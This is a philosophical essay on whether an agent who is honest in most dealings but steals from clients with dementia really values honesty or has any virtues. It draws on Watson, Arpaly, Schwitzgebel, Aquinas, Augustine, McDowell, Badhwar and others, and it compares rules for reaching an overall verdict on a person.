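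Some philosophers hold that a person's values are what she endorses on reflection. Frankfurt explained endorsement in terms of desires about desires. An addict may want a drug but also want not to be moved by that desire, in which case the craving is in some sense not his own. Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and a person with several of them might not care which one prevailed. Frankfurt had tried to prevent this by saying that a person can commit herself decisively to one desire, but Watson thought this arbitrary. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure".

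Watson himself thinks that valuing something is different from wanting it, however strongly. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so. Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as part of a good and defensible life. If the bookkeeper's Sunday statement meets this standard, she values honesty, and she steals because of a desire that she doesn't value.

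Watson sees two complications. A desire can colour a person's judgement for as long as it lasts, so the bookkeeper might sincerely think the money is unclaimed while she has the account open, and be appalled by that thought on Sunday. He also says that if a supposed value never inclines someone to act in the appropriate circumstances, that is evidence that she doesn't hold it. Honesty obviously motivates the bookkeeper when she deals with her other clients, but we don't know whether it motivates her at all when she is alone with one of these four accounts.

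Nomy Arpaly would give the Sunday statement much less weight. One of her favourite examples is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to report Jim, a runaway slave, but doesn't do it in Mark Twain's novel. According to Metapsychology's review of her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, she thinks most of us will judge that Huck did something good and praiseworthy, though his own beliefs condemn it. Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that a careful reading of the novel doesn't support the lessons she draws from it. But Arpaly's point doesn't depend on the novel, as long as someone like the Huck she describes is possible.

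*Inverse enkrasia and the real self* groups Arpaly's kind of view with those on which people need not endorse, or even know about, their true values. The bookkeeper can be worse than her principles if Huck can be better than his. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly distinguishes wanting to do the right thing from caring about whatever makes it right, such as somebody's wellbeing. On Sunday the bookkeeper may sincerely want to be honest and still not care much what happens to a confused client.

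Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self*, hold that blame depends on how well the motive fits into the agent's whole personality, meaning how deep it goes and how little it conflicts with her other deep beliefs and desires. If the bookkeeper steals out of a contempt for helpless people that also shows in her jokes and in how she treats waiters, the thefts count heavily against her. They count less if she steals out of a greed that conflicts with almost everything else she cares about.

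Eric Schwitzgebel would resist answering yes or no. On his view, having an attitude means having a pattern of dispositions to act, feel and think in the ways people associate with it, and someone can have only part of that pattern. In a 2010 paper, *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he imagines a professor, Juliet, who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is more surprised when a black student says something clever than when other students do, and she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black student is bright. Schwitzgebel thinks we should describe which of the relevant dispositions Juliet has and which she lacks, rather than insist that she either believes the races are equally intelligent or doesn't.

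We could describe the bookkeeper in the same way. She reports her own errors and dislikes cheating in others, but feels no such dislike when she falsifies four particular accounts. Some dispositions are more central to an attitude than others, and being honest with people who can't protect themselves seems more central to valuing honesty than owning up to a small billing error. So it would be misleading to conclude from her 146 honest relationships that she is 97% of the way to valuing honesty.

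Donald Davidson holds that we work out what someone believes and wants by finding the attitudes that make the best sense of everything she says and does, assuming she is mostly reasonable. Daniel Dennett asks which beliefs and desires would best predict her behaviour. "She values honesty" correctly predicts how she will treat 146 of her 150 clients. "She thinks she owes honesty only to people who can check" correctly predicts how she will treat all 150. It also fits how she handled the billing errors, since those clients could have found them even if they never would have.

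The second interpretation predicts the thefts better, but it doesn't explain why she is ashamed on Sundays. An interpreter who also wants to explain the shame may prefer to say that she values honesty but sometimes gives in to greed. Dennett accepts that two interpretations can sometimes do equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. Someone could interpret the language model in the same way, but that would leave open whether the values belonged to the model or only to the persona it presents.

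The ashamed bookkeeper values honesty on Watson's account, at least if it motivates her somewhat when she steals. Arpaly would doubt that she cares enough about these clients, Schwitzgebel would say that she partly values honesty, and Davidson or Dennett would want to know more about her shame. If she defended the thefts on Sundays too, these philosophers would mostly agree, because none of them would have much reason to say that she valued honesty toward clients with dementia.

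Even in the case of the ashamed bookkeeper, Watson's account and Arpaly and Schroeder's differ less than they seem to. If she hesitates over each withdrawal, or sometimes puts part of the money back, then she has some motivation to be honest, and Watson can say that she values honesty. Arpaly and Schroeder could treat the same hesitation as a sign that the theft conflicts with something deep in her. But if she feels nothing until Sunday, her statement may only describe the kind of person she would like to be.

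### Keeping one part of life separate

Most people's priorities shift a little from place to place. In *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014), Jeff Sebo describes someone who puts career ahead of family at work and family ahead of career at home. He thinks it can be useful to speak of this person's "work self" and "family self". A decent person could have either set of priorities. It is harder to judge someone who is decent in one part of life and does terrible things in another.

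The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied an extreme case in *The Nazi Doctors* (1986). He interviewed 28 doctors who had been involved in Nazi medicine and 80 former Auschwitz prisoners who had worked on the camp's medical blocks. SS doctors at Auschwitz chose which new arrivals would go to the gas chambers, and some of the same men were affectionate husbands and fathers. Lifton called the process that made this possible "doubling". On his account, a doctor formed an "Auschwitz self" that worked as a complete self within the camp, with its own standards for good work. His earlier self continued alongside it and let him keep thinking of himself as a humane physician.

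Lifton didn't think that doubling excused anyone. He held the doctors responsible for it, even if they weren't fully conscious of doing it. His evidence is weaker because he spoke to them decades later, when they had good reason to present the men they had been at Auschwitz as different people. The doctors had also joined an institution that demanded and rewarded a second self. Nobody demanded one of the bookkeeper, so if she has a separate self for these four accounts, she built it on her own.

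Watson suspects that when a person's standpoint is divided severely enough, she no longer has a standpoint at all. If so, it may be pointless to ask what such a person really values. But the bookkeeper doesn't seem to be that divided. She remembers the thefts, plans around the relatives, and uses the same skills and ledger for all her clients.

The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement offers an explanation that doesn't need a second self. In his theory, people have moral standards that normally restrain them, but they find ways to keep those standards from applying to a particular act. They may give it a mild name, compare it with something worse, play down the harm, shift responsibility to someone else, or think of the victim as less than human. The bookkeeper might call her withdrawals "tidying up" and tell herself that the client won't miss the money and that the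 family never visits.

In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues asked students to set the strength of electric shocks for people who had supposedly made poor decisions. No one received a shock. Students who overheard an assistant describe these people as little better than animals chose stronger shocks than those who overheard a neutral or kind description. This is good evidence that a few words can weaken ordinary people's restraint. It doesn't show that people choose such words for themselves so they can do what they already wanted to do, which is what the bookkeeper would be doing.

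If Bandura is right, her excuses are a mildly hopeful sign, because someone with no standards against stealing would have none to disengage. But people also make excuses to look better to others, so it matters whether she calls the stealing "tidying up" in a private diary or only when an auditor asks.

Peter Goldie looked to people's emotions to explain why someone can be kind to some people and cruel to others. Axtell, in *Partiality Traps and our Need for Risk-Aware Ethics and Epistemology*, reports some of his examples, including a father who is kind to his children but cruel to his wife, and a woman kind to her family but mean to her employees. Goldie thought that such people have the right feelings only toward certain others, and sincerely use words like "kind" and "honest" only where they have those feelings. He concluded that we should not credit them with the general virtue. Axtell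 also cites Kwame Anthony Appiah's observation that an outsider often notices such inconsistencies when the person concerned does not.

Goldie's idea suggests another test, which is to show the bookkeeper a newspaper story about a bookkeeper in another town who robbed a man with dementia. If she doesn't see why anyone would object, her sense of what counts as stealing may not extend to people like him. If she is outraged, she does count such cases as stealing and makes an exception for herself. Her outrage would fit Bandura's account better than Goldie's.

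It remains unclear whether someone with a separate compartment of this kind has good values in the rest of her life, or values that always came with a condition. A value can be real even if it has a condition, as when a mother loves her own children more than other people's partly because they are hers. But the bookkeeper's condition has nothing to do with why honesty matters. Suppose a client she has served honestly for ten years develops dementia and his daughter moves abroad. He needs his savings as much as before and has even more reason to want an honest bookkeeper, so if she had been honest for his sake, she would have more reason to be honest now. If she begins to steal from him without a qualm, it seems that her honesty always depended on his being able to check.

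If she begins to steal from him and is miserable about it, that conclusion is less certain, because someone can really hold a value and still give in to a strong temptation. A judge could learn more from occasions when the two parts of her life meet. A friend might ask her to look after the accounts of his mother, who has dementia. If she confesses and repays what she took from the others, her honesty was probably real, and she had been able to steal partly because she didn't apply it to their accounts. If she makes an excuse and turns the work down, she at least seems to know that she can't steal from his mother and be an honest friend to him. If she accepts and robs the mother too, her friend should doubt that she was ever honest with him for his sake.

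## Deciding whether the good conduct elsewhere is still virtue

Much of the good the bookkeeper does has nothing to do with clients who have dementia. Her friends get her help and her money. But some philosophers would deny that any of this is virtue, because they think nobody can be truly generous while robbing people who can't protect themselves. Others think she really is both generous and dishonest.

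A bookkeeper who steals at every opportunity from one kind of client isn't fully honest, and we don't need a theory of how the virtues fit together to see why. The reciprocity of the virtues is the much stronger claim that whoever fully has one virtue has them all. If that is true, the bookkeeper isn't fully generous, patient or brave either.

### Aristotle's argument from practical wisdom

At the end of Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defends reciprocity against people who think that someone can have one virtue without another, because nobody has an equal natural inclination to all of them. He agrees with them about natural inclinations, since a boy may be born both bold and greedy. But an inclination without understanding can do harm, and Aristotle compares it to a strong body that moves without sight and falls heavily. Full virtue needs practical wisdom as well as the inclination.

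As Badhwar sets out the rest of the argument, every virtue requires practical wisdom, practical wisdom is a single thing, and anyone who has it has all the virtues. So anyone who has one virtue has the others too.

Practical wisdom requires good character because it includes seeing which aims are worth having, and greed distorts a person's view of that. Bad people can still plan well. The bookkeeper, for example, knows which relatives read the statements. Aristotle would call this cleverness, which is skill in reaching whatever aim a person happens to have.

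The claim that practical wisdom is one thing is easier to doubt. A carpenter may be hopeless at making shoes, so perhaps a person can be wise about friendship and foolish about money. Thomas Aquinas considered this objection in the thirteenth century, in *Whether the moral virtues are connected with one another?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*. He replied that a person's aims are like the first principles of a science. Someone who denies that a whole is greater than its part can't learn geometry, because he will go wrong in one proof after another. Aquinas also thought that people's actions affect one another in a way that the things they make do not, so bad judgement in one part of life will cause trouble in others.

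If he is right, the bookkeeper's error should show up in many places. If she believed that a loss nobody notices isn't a loss, she would have no reason to report billing errors that her clients would never have found, but she does report them. She may instead believe that she owes honesty only to people who can check. This principle gives the right answer for 146 of her clients and the wrong one for the other four, and Aquinas could fairly say that even her right answers rest on a mistake. But this explains only what is wrong with her honesty, not why the same mistake would spoil her judgement when a friend needs a lift to hospital.

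Badhwar thinks Aristotle himself gives an example of wisdom in only one area. Aristotle mentions people who are cowards in war but face the loss of money with confidence, and he calls them brave only "by similarity" with brave soldiers. Badhwar argues that, whatever he calls them, they judge well about money and badly on the battlefield, so practical wisdom can be present in one part of a life and missing from another.

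### McDowell's argument from right conduct

A more recent argument reaches Aristotle's conclusion without assuming at the start that practical wisdom is one thing. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, begins with what a virtue does for the person who has it. His argument has five steps:

1. A virtue leads only to right conduct. A trait that sometimes leads a person to act wrongly may be useful or attractive, but it isn't a virtue.
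2. One situation may call on several virtues at once. For example, an action may upset one person, which matters to kindness, while another person has a right to it, which matters to fairness.
3. Someone who notices feelings but not rights will sometimes do the wrong thing in such a situation, out of gentleness. Her gentleness is therefore not the virtue of kindness. To have that virtue, she must be able to tell when a right matters more than a feeling, and this ability belongs to fairness.
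4. There is no limit to which considerations can turn up together, so the same reasoning applies to all the other virtues.
5. Nobody, therefore, can fully have one virtue without having all of them.

To apply this to the bookkeeper, suppose she has a friend who will lose her flat unless she finds £2,000 by Friday. The bookkeeper has no savings left, but she controls the account of a client with dementia. Someone both generous and just would look for another way to help. The bookkeeper may well take the client's money, and the more she wants to help, the more likely she is to take it. If she does, her generosity will have led her to do wrong, so by step 1 it isn't a virtue.

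McDowell's argument doesn't require that she ever be in this position. Bailey (2010), in *What Knowledge is Necessary for Virtue?*, gives the example of a military commander, who can be brave in a battle that gives him no occasion for generosity. But if generosity had mattered and he wouldn't have known how it affected what courage required of him, he doesn't fully have courage, even if he never finds this out in his career.

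McDowell also demands that a virtuous person not see a reason to act against virtue, even one that her other reasons outweigh. When courage requires a brave person to stay, she doesn't see the danger as a reason to leave. Similarly, a fully honest bookkeeper would not treat "nobody would notice" as even a weak reason for taking a client's money. A merely continent bookkeeper, who is tempted but resists, therefore falls short of full honesty.

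People often confuse reciprocity with a claim Plato attributes to Socrates. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates asks whether the virtues are like the parts of a face, which differ from one another, or like pieces of gold, which differ only in size. He then argues that the virtues all amount to knowledge of good and bad, and that this knowledge is enough to make people act well. If he is right, a bookkeeper who really knew that stealing was bad would not steal, and nobody could do wrong through weakness of will.

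Aristotle allows for weakness of will, and he thinks courage and generosity are different virtues that always occur together in their full form, much as a heart and a liver are different organs but neither can keep working without the other. McDowell is closer to Socrates. He concludes that there is only one ability, the ability to see what a situation requires, and that we use words like "kindness" and "fairness" to sort the things people do with it. Someone can accept all five steps above without accepting this conclusion.

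### Guilty in one point, guilty of all

Christian writers met the same question in the Letter of James, which says that anyone who keeps the whole law but fails in one point is guilty of all of it (2:10). Just before this, James describes a congregation that gives a rich man a good seat and tells a poor man to stand. In 415, Augustine wrote to the Bible scholar Jerome (*Letter 167*) to ask how to understand the verse, because it seemed to make a man who seats people unfairly guilty of murder, adultery and sacrilege as well.

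Augustine saw that the philosophers' doctrine would support the verse, because it implied that a person who lacked one virtue lacked them all. He also thought there was a good argument for the doctrine. Prudence, his term for practical wisdom, can't be cowardly, unjust or intemperate and still be prudence, so anyone who has it also has courage, justice and temperance. He tested this on the Roman conspirator Catiline, who could endure cold, hunger and lack of sleep to an incredible degree and whose followers thought him very brave. Augustine answered that Catiline chose evil ends, lived dissolutely and plotted to overthrow the republic, so his endurance was a hardihood that only resembled courage.

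But Augustine went on to doubt the doctrine, which he said was the view of clever men and not a revelation. His counterexample was a woman who is faithful to her husband because God commands it. Her faithfulness is plainly a virtue. Yet she sins, as everyone does, and every sin comes from some vice. If one virtue brought all the others with it, she would have no vices. So either her faithfulness isn't a virtue, which he found absurd, or a person can have one virtue without having them all.

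Augustine preferred to think of virtue as a matter of degree. The Stoics had compared a person on the way to wisdom to a drowning man, who can't breathe whether he is a mile below the surface or an inch. Augustine instead compared this person to someone walking out of a deep cave, who has more light with every step. He added that light can fall on one part of a body and leave another dark, so a person may have plenty of compassion and still lack self-control. This describes the bookkeeper fairly well.

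Augustine could therefore not explain the verse by saying that someone with one fault has every fault. According to an editor's summary printed with *Letter CXXXII. From Augustine* (the same letter, as numbered in Jerome's collected correspondence), his solution was that every breach of the law is a breach of love. The man who humiliates a poor visitor offends against the love that all the commandments depend on, but he hasn't committed a murder. By the same reasoning, the bookkeeper's thefts would offend against something that also underlies kindness and fairness. That is a serious criticism, but it doesn't imply that she has treated anyone else badly. Augustine also pointed out that even if lacking one virtue did mean lacking them all, some sins could still be much worse than others.

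Aquinas kept the doctrine but limited it to perfect virtue. He described an imperfect virtue as an inclination to do some kind of good deed, which a person may have by nature or from practice. A person can have one imperfect virtue without the others, as many people give generously but are unchaste. A perfect virtue inclines a person to do the good deed well, which takes practical wisdom, and anyone who has one perfect virtue has them all. In his example, a man who practises controlling his anger but not his other desires acquires a real habit of restraint, but not a perfect virtue. Aquinas would say much the same about the bookkeeper's generosity.

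This makes his view less harsh than it first appears, since he doesn't deny that a person with serious faults can have good habits. *Aquinas, Scotus, and the Fragmentation of Virtuous Character* goes further and argues that Aquinas did somewhat more to break up the idea of a single virtuous character than readers usually notice, and that Duns Scotus, the later medieval philosopher whom historians usually credit with attacking the old doctrine, did somewhat less than they suppose.

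Neither Augustine nor Aquinas thought that having one vice means having them all. Augustine observed that one virtue often has two opposite vices, as courage has cowardice and rashness, and that a drunkard who gives up drink may become a miser. Aquinas explained why in a later question of the *Summa*. People with perfect virtue all aim to follow reason, so their virtues share that aim. People who do wrong each pursue some particular thing they want, such as money or revenge, and these aims don't tend to go together and sometimes conflict. The bookkeeper's greed might even make her less likely to have some other vices, such as extravagance.

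### How much one virtue needs the others

Several philosophers have tried to keep what is plausible in reciprocity without concluding that one fault undoes every virtue. As Bailey explains, Watson (1984), in *Virtues in excess*, accepts McDowell's premises but argues that they support less than McDowell thinks. On this view, a fully generous person has to recognise what justice requires whenever justice affects what would be generous. But misjudging a question of justice that has nothing to do with generosity does not make her less generous.

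When the bookkeeper empties a client's account to pay for a holiday, she is being unjust, but she isn't trying to be generous, so on Watson's view the theft doesn't by itself count against her generosity. A better test is whether she would give stolen money to the friend who is about to lose her flat. If she would never give a friend stolen money, she may still be generous. If she would do it without hesitation, she doesn't know what generosity requires when the money belongs to someone else, and Watson would have to agree that she isn't fully generous.

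Bailey accepts Watson's point but thinks it doesn't change much. Generosity and justice can both matter in so many situations that someone who always got generosity right would have to be very nearly just. It would also be strange for a person to understand kindness only in cases where justice was at stake too. This is a good reply about people who are unjust in general, but it is weaker for the bookkeeper, who is already just in most of her dealings. Few situations would involve both her generosity and her one failing, but some would, and full virtue allows no exceptions.

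In *The limited unity of virtue*, Badhwar (1996) limits the doctrine by dividing life into areas of practical concern, such as family and career. The blog post *What's up with the unity of the virtues?* (2021) quotes her thesis, which has three parts. Having a virtue in one area doesn't mean having it, or any other virtue, in another. But it does rule out vice in most other areas, along with ignorance of the basic elements of other people's good. Within a single area, each virtue requires the rest, so someone who is kind to her friends must also be just, generous, temperate and courageous toward them.

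Whether the bookkeeper has any virtues at work depends on what counts as an area. If her work is one area, her thefts mean she has no virtues there, and her patience with the other 146 clients is only good behaviour. Her friendships could still be virtuous, because Badhwar excludes vice from most other areas, not all. But if "clients who can't check" is a separate area, she could have every virtue at work except with those four people. A judge who wanted to defend her could keep dividing her life into smaller areas until each vice had its own.

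Badhwar can partly avoid this. She counts areas as separate only if a person can keep them separate psychologically, and the bookkeeper uses the same ledger and skills for all her clients. She also wouldn't count a very local good trait, such as being generous only with coloured buttons, as a virtue. So the most natural reading of her view is that the bookkeeper may be a virtuous friend but isn't a virtuous bookkeeper.

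The blog post also questions whether the virtues require one another even within one area. It describes someone who is devoted to helping people in danger but has no patience with their feelings, and who seems brave but not kind. We could reply that physical rescue and emotional support are separate areas, but then Badhwar's thesis would tell us very little. Julia Annas, whom the post quotes, objects instead to separating areas of life. She describes a trial lawyer who is combative in court and cooperative at home, and argues that keeping the two apart will bring painful conflicts that are hard to predict. The bookkeeper would face such a conflict if a close friend developed dementia and asked her to look after his money.

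Bailey starts from the thought that some virtues are closer to one another than others. Compassion, kindness and generosity are very close, because all three require a person to look beyond herself and understand how things are for someone else. Honesty and justice are fairly close, since an honest person cares about the truth and a just person cares about what people really owe one another. Justice and kindness are further apart, as are courage and temperance (enjoying pleasures in moderation). A person can be well advanced in one virtue and struggle with a distant one, but it is hard to imagine someone notably kind who is not at all compassionate.

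On this view, the reason for the thefts helps us judge which of the bookkeeper's other virtues survive. If she steals because she doesn't much care what people owe to one another, we should mainly doubt her fairness elsewhere, for example when she splits a bill or divides work with a colleague. If she steals because confused people don't seem quite real to her, her failing is closer to a lack of compassion, and we should look harder at her kindness to friends. In both cases, we would have little reason to doubt her courage on a mountain.

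Bailey's view also helps with a dispute over what our surprise at inconsistent characters shows about the virtues. Rosalind Hursthouse, quoted in the blog post, notes that we are puzzled to learn that a man who rescued a stranger from a fire is also a rapist. She argues that we wouldn't be puzzled if we thought of the virtues as separate traits. According to the post, we might be surprised just because virtues tend to go together, as a man who can lift twice as much as his friend will usually beat him at arm wrestling. Our surprise can't settle whether good traits do tend to go together, which is a question for psychologists. But Bailey suspects that everyone would be more surprised to find a kind person ungenerous than to find an honest person ungenerous, and reciprocity alone doesn't explain the difference.

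She still accepts reciprocity, but as a description of ideal virtue, and would let us call real people kind or just if they are extremely reliable despite a few minor lapses. In her later paper, Badhwar likewise says that someone who is kind in most important contexts and surprisingly unkind in a few is still "pretty kind", just as a skein of mostly red wool is still pretty red.

It would be generous to call the bookkeeper pretty honest, even though she is honest with more than 97% of her clients. Her thefts aren't minor, and they aren't lapses, since they happen every time the conditions are right. Badhwar makes an exception for very serious wrongs, and says that someone who has murdered one person for an inheritance isn't just, or even mostly just. She also reads Aristotle as allowing that a virtuous man may commit fraud or adultery under great temptation and remain virtuous, provided that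 such acts don't become a theme of his life. Stealing from a client with dementia is much less serious than murder, but the bookkeeper has done it four times out of four. The thefts themselves give us no reason to deny that she is pretty kind to her friends.

### One grave fault in an admirable life

Some philosophers reject reciprocity outright, mainly because of what it implies about people we admire. Peter Geach called the doctrine "odious". He thought the world would look terrible if one grave, habitual fault meant that all of a person's apparent virtues were a sham.

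The doctrine could be true even if it is unpleasant, and much of the unpleasantness disappears if we read it, as Aquinas did, as a claim about perfect virtue only. On that reading, the bookkeeper's friends have to accept that her generosity has a limit they hadn't noticed, but they can still believe her help was sincere.

Geach also conceded that a lack of courage can undermine any other virtue, which helps explain why the argument is persuasive. Annas gives the example of a compassionate person who is too timid to stand up to a bully, so victims can't rely on his compassion. But the dependence may run mostly in one direction, since a brave person who isn't particularly compassionate can still be relied on to face danger. Generosity similarly seems to depend on honesty more than honesty does on generosity because, as Annas notes, Aristotle requires a generous person to take from the right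 sources as well as give to the right people. If the bookkeeper lends her friends money she stole, we can object to her generosity directly, without relying on any general doctrine about the virtues.

Bailey uses Mohandas Gandhi to show why the doctrine is hard to accept. People admire Gandhi above all for his fortitude, which he showed in prison and during long fasts. But he seems to have been too controlling as a father, and he opposed his eldest son's wish to train as a barrister in England, as Gandhi himself had done. The doctrine implies that Gandhi lacked fortitude because he treated his sons badly, which is very hard to believe.

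A defender of reciprocity could say that Gandhi's treatment of his son and his public fortitude are connected. Augustine warned that obstinacy often passes for firmness. If Gandhi refused to listen to his son in the same spirit in which he refused to obey unjust laws, some of his apparent fortitude may have been stubbornness that happened to serve a good cause. This is the best version of the objection because, if it is right, the fortitude itself was flawed. But it would need evidence about what moved Gandhi in each case. Someone can stand firm for good reasons in public and bad reasons at home, and then the fault at home is no reason to doubt his fortitude in public.

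The weaker theses can all explain this case more easily. Watson can say that Gandhi's failings as a father didn't affect what fortitude required of him in prison. Badhwar can say that politics and family are different areas of life. Bailey can say that fortitude is not closely related to the sensitivity to other people's wishes that Gandhi lacked with his sons, so he could be far advanced in one and not the other. On the same grounds, the bookkeeper's courage and patience could still be virtues. But she has done something much worse than Gandhi, and anyone who calls her generous has to explain why a generous person's concern for others would stop so abruptly at clients with dementia.

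Robert Adams would find this question less troubling. In *A Theory of Virtue* (2006), he describes virtue as a lasting excellence in being for what is good. He argues that this excellence can be real even if it is fragmentary or depends on favourable circumstances. People often learn to act well in one part of life first, and may not extend what they have learned to other parts. Adams also separates whether someone has a particular virtue from whether her character as a whole is good. If the bookkeeper helps her friends for their own sake and does it well, he could count that as a virtue without excusing the thefts.

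Adams's account fits the way most people talk about their friends and relatives, but it depends heavily on what counts as "excellence". A defender of Aristotle will say that concern for other people isn't excellent if it doesn't extend to those who have lost their memory. Adams can answer that no human excellence is complete, and that a surgeon who can operate only on adults is still skilled. But the surgeon knows her limits and refers children to someone else, whereas the bookkeeper continues to work for the clients she steals from.

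### Whether a virtue can lead someone to do wrong

McDowell's argument depends on his first step, that a virtue leads only to right conduct. The usual counterexample is a brave Nazi officer who stays calm under fire and holds a position others would have abandoned, in the service of a regime that murders millions. His steadiness makes him better at doing wrong. If it is still courage, and courage is a virtue, then a virtue can lead to terrible conduct.

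According to Bailey, Daniel Jacobson accepts that bravery makes the Nazi more admirable, though only in a limited sense that he doesn't specify. Linda Zagzebski tries to explain that sense by comparing the Nazi to a cellist who has just begun to learn the correct technique. The cellist plays worse at first, but he is closer to playing well than someone who keeps to the old, faulty method. Similarly, the Nazi's bravery makes him worse now, but if he ever took up a good cause, he would be a better person than a well-meaning coward.

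Bailey replies that what the Nazi might do with different aims isn't enough to make his present trait a virtue. We can admit that he has something that could become part of courage. But if we already call it courage, we have to say either that he is as excellent in this respect as someone who faces danger for good reasons, or that a virtue doesn't make a person excellent. She finds the first option very unappealing. She admits that there is no decisive argument against the second and that the matter depends on intuition, but she thinks that if we accepted it, we would lose a useful way to distinguish people who get things right from people who merely could.

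This dispute is partly about a word, since everyone agrees that the Nazi stays calm under fire and that he does so for a bad cause. It also matters less than it may seem to the reciprocity thesis, which says that every virtue requires all the others. Geach found the thesis odious but still denied that facing danger for an evil cause is courage. He could hold both views because the Nazi's steadiness directly serves the evil, so we can deny that it is a virtue without accepting the thesis.

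The bookkeeper has some traits like this. She needs patience to make false entries over several weeks, and her care with figures helps her hide them. People who deny that the Nazi has courage might, for the same reason, deny that these traits are virtues when she uses them to steal. But lending her own money to a friend doesn't help her steal, so they still need McDowell's more general argument to deny that she is generous.

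The first step also has a problem with well-meaning people who don't know enough. Someone who finds a man half frozen in the snow may rub his skin to warm him, which is the wrong treatment and can injure him. If a virtue leads only to right conduct, this rescuer isn't fully kind. Terence Irwin objects that, by this standard, a completely virtuous person would have to be a doctor or a plumber. Philippa Foot and Hursthouse try to avoid the problem by requiring only the knowledge that anyone can gain in an ordinary life. Bailey finds this appealing at first but ultimately unsatisfactory, because if virtue means always getting things right, it doesn't explain why knowledge beyond that limit should make no difference to virtue.

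She proposes a matter of degree instead of a cut-off, so knowledge can be closer to or further from the centre of a particular virtue. Knowing the right treatment for hypothermia is far from the centre of kindness, while understanding how easily people make mistakes is close to the centre of forgiveness. This doesn't help the bookkeeper, who fails to grasp, or grasps and ignores, that people can be wronged when they are confused. Few things are closer to the centre of honesty toward clients than understanding that.

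Gopal Sreenivasan, who rejects the unity of the virtues, objects more directly to the first step. He accepts that the best argument for unity begins with the idea that true virtue can't lead a person morally astray. But he argues that nothing could protect a person's virtues completely from moral error, as this idea requires. One reason is that there is more to morality than virtue. There may be moral considerations that no virtue makes a person sensitive to, so even someone with every virtue could miss them and do wrong.

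If Sreenivasan is right, adding the missing virtues would not guarantee right conduct either. McDowell would then have to say either that nobody could have any virtue, even in principle, or that a virtue sometimes leads to wrong conduct. If he accepts the second, he can no longer argue that the bookkeeper's generosity isn't a virtue just because it might one day lead her to give away a client's money.

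McDowell's defenders could answer that there is a virtue for every moral consideration, named or not. They could also define virtue as whatever makes a person sensitive to all such considerations, which is close to McDowell's own description of a single ability to see what a situation requires. That would save the first step, but it would make reciprocity true mostly by definition, and we could no longer use it to learn anything new about the bookkeeper. We would know from her stealing that she lacks this complete ability, but we would still have to find out how well she treats her friends.

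### Lacking virtue without being bad

If reciprocity is true in its strongest form, the bookkeeper has no virtue in the full sense, and her generosity, patience and courage are at best good habits. But it doesn't follow that she has any vice other than the one we already knew about. Someone who isn't fully generous may be mean, or she may give gladly but would misjudge a few unusual cases.

Aquinas discusses someone in almost exactly this position in the question of the *Summa* where he denies that vices are all connected. A person who repeats one kind of wrong, he says, builds up a vice that destroys the opposite virtue. She also loses practical wisdom, without which her other moral virtues are no longer perfect. But her inclinations to do good remain, and as long as they do, he says, she doesn't have the vices opposed to those other virtues. On this view, the bookkeeper would lose the full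 virtue of generosity without becoming stingy.

Reciprocity also applies to far too many people to show that she is bad. A colleague whose only fault is losing his temper with his children lacks full virtue too, as do Gandhi and Augustine's faithful wife. If this made a person bad, nearly everyone would be bad, and calling the bookkeeper bad would hardly distinguish her from anyone else. She differs from her colleague because her wrongdoing is much more serious and she does it every time she can. Kant thought that nobody could be partly good and partly bad, which would let us move straight from "not good" to "bad", but his reasons for this don't come from reciprocity.

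## Moving from separate traits to a verdict on the whole agent

Suppose a judge has decided that the bookkeeper really is a generous friend and a patient colleague, and that she also has a vice of stealing from clients who can't check. People who know her will still ask whether she is a bad person, and to answer them the judge needs a way to get from several traits to one verdict.

### Four rules

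Imagine someone like her with ten moral traits. The judge scores the nine good ones at +6 each and the tenth, a vice, at −40.

One rule is to add up the scores. The total is +14, so she comes out somewhat good. Another rule counts a person as bad if any one of her traits is bad enough. If a score of −30 or below is bad enough, she is bad, however many good traits she has. A third rule counts a person as bad only if she is bad throughout, and she isn't, because nine of her traits are good. The last rule is to look for one principle that explains all ten traits and judge her by that. We can't apply this rule from the scores alone, because they record how good or bad each trait is but not why she has it.

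The sum depends heavily on choices that are hard to defend. If one of the nine good traits is kindness, another judge might split it into kindness to friends, to strangers and to animals, at +6 each. The total then rises to +26, though nothing about her has changed. With the original nine traits, a judge who scores the vice at −60 instead of −40 gets a total of −6, which makes her slightly bad. It is hard to say why a vice should score −40 rather than −60.

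| How the judge scores her | Sum | Does any trait reach −30? | Is she bad throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine traits at +6, one at −40 | +14 | Yes | No |
| One good trait counted as three | +26 | Yes | No |
| The vice scored at −60 | −6 | Yes | No |
| The vice counted as two, at −20 each | +14 | No | No |

The last line of the table shows that judging an agent by her worst trait has this problem too. If the judge divides the vice into greed and contempt for confused people, neither half reaches −30, and the agent no longer counts as bad. The judge can partly avoid this by asking whether the two halves ever operate separately. If the agent is greedy only toward people she also looks down on, counting two vices is artificial.

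Adding also lets enough small virtues make up for any vice. Seven more good traits at +6 would more than cancel a second vice at −40. If the nurse who poisons patients without relatives had enough minor virtues, such as punctuality, tidiness and cheerfulness, she would count as a good person. A defender of the rule could limit how much minor virtues count for, so that no number of them could outweigh a poisoning, but then one very bad trait would decide the verdict after all.

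The rule works better for ordinary people. Someone with nine modest virtues and one modest vice, at −6, has a total of +48, and no reasonable change in the scoring would make that negative. The rule is least reliable for an agent with a narrow, grave disposition, because the verdict then depends on one number that nobody knows how to set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that "aggregative" accounts of evil people are possible, but that it is doubtful any theorist currently holds one.

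### How bad a single vice is

If one trait can decide the verdict, we need to know how bad a trait is. Barry adopts the philosopher Thomas Hurka's two measures of a vice. The first is its intensity, or how strongly it moves a person to act. If Rosencrantz badly wants to make Hamlet suffer and Guildenstern only faintly wants to, Rosencrantz is crueller. The second is how bad the vice's object is, meaning what it is directed at. Malevolence aims at harm to people who don't deserve it, while rudeness aims at giving offence, so malevolence is worse even if both are equally intense. Hurka also applies the second measure within one vice, since it is worse to enjoy someone's agony than their mild pain.

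A vice can be extreme in one of these ways and not the other. Some people are rude at every opportunity, and some are malicious but never act on it. Barry thinks neither kind of person is likely to be evil, because evil requires vices that are extreme in both ways.

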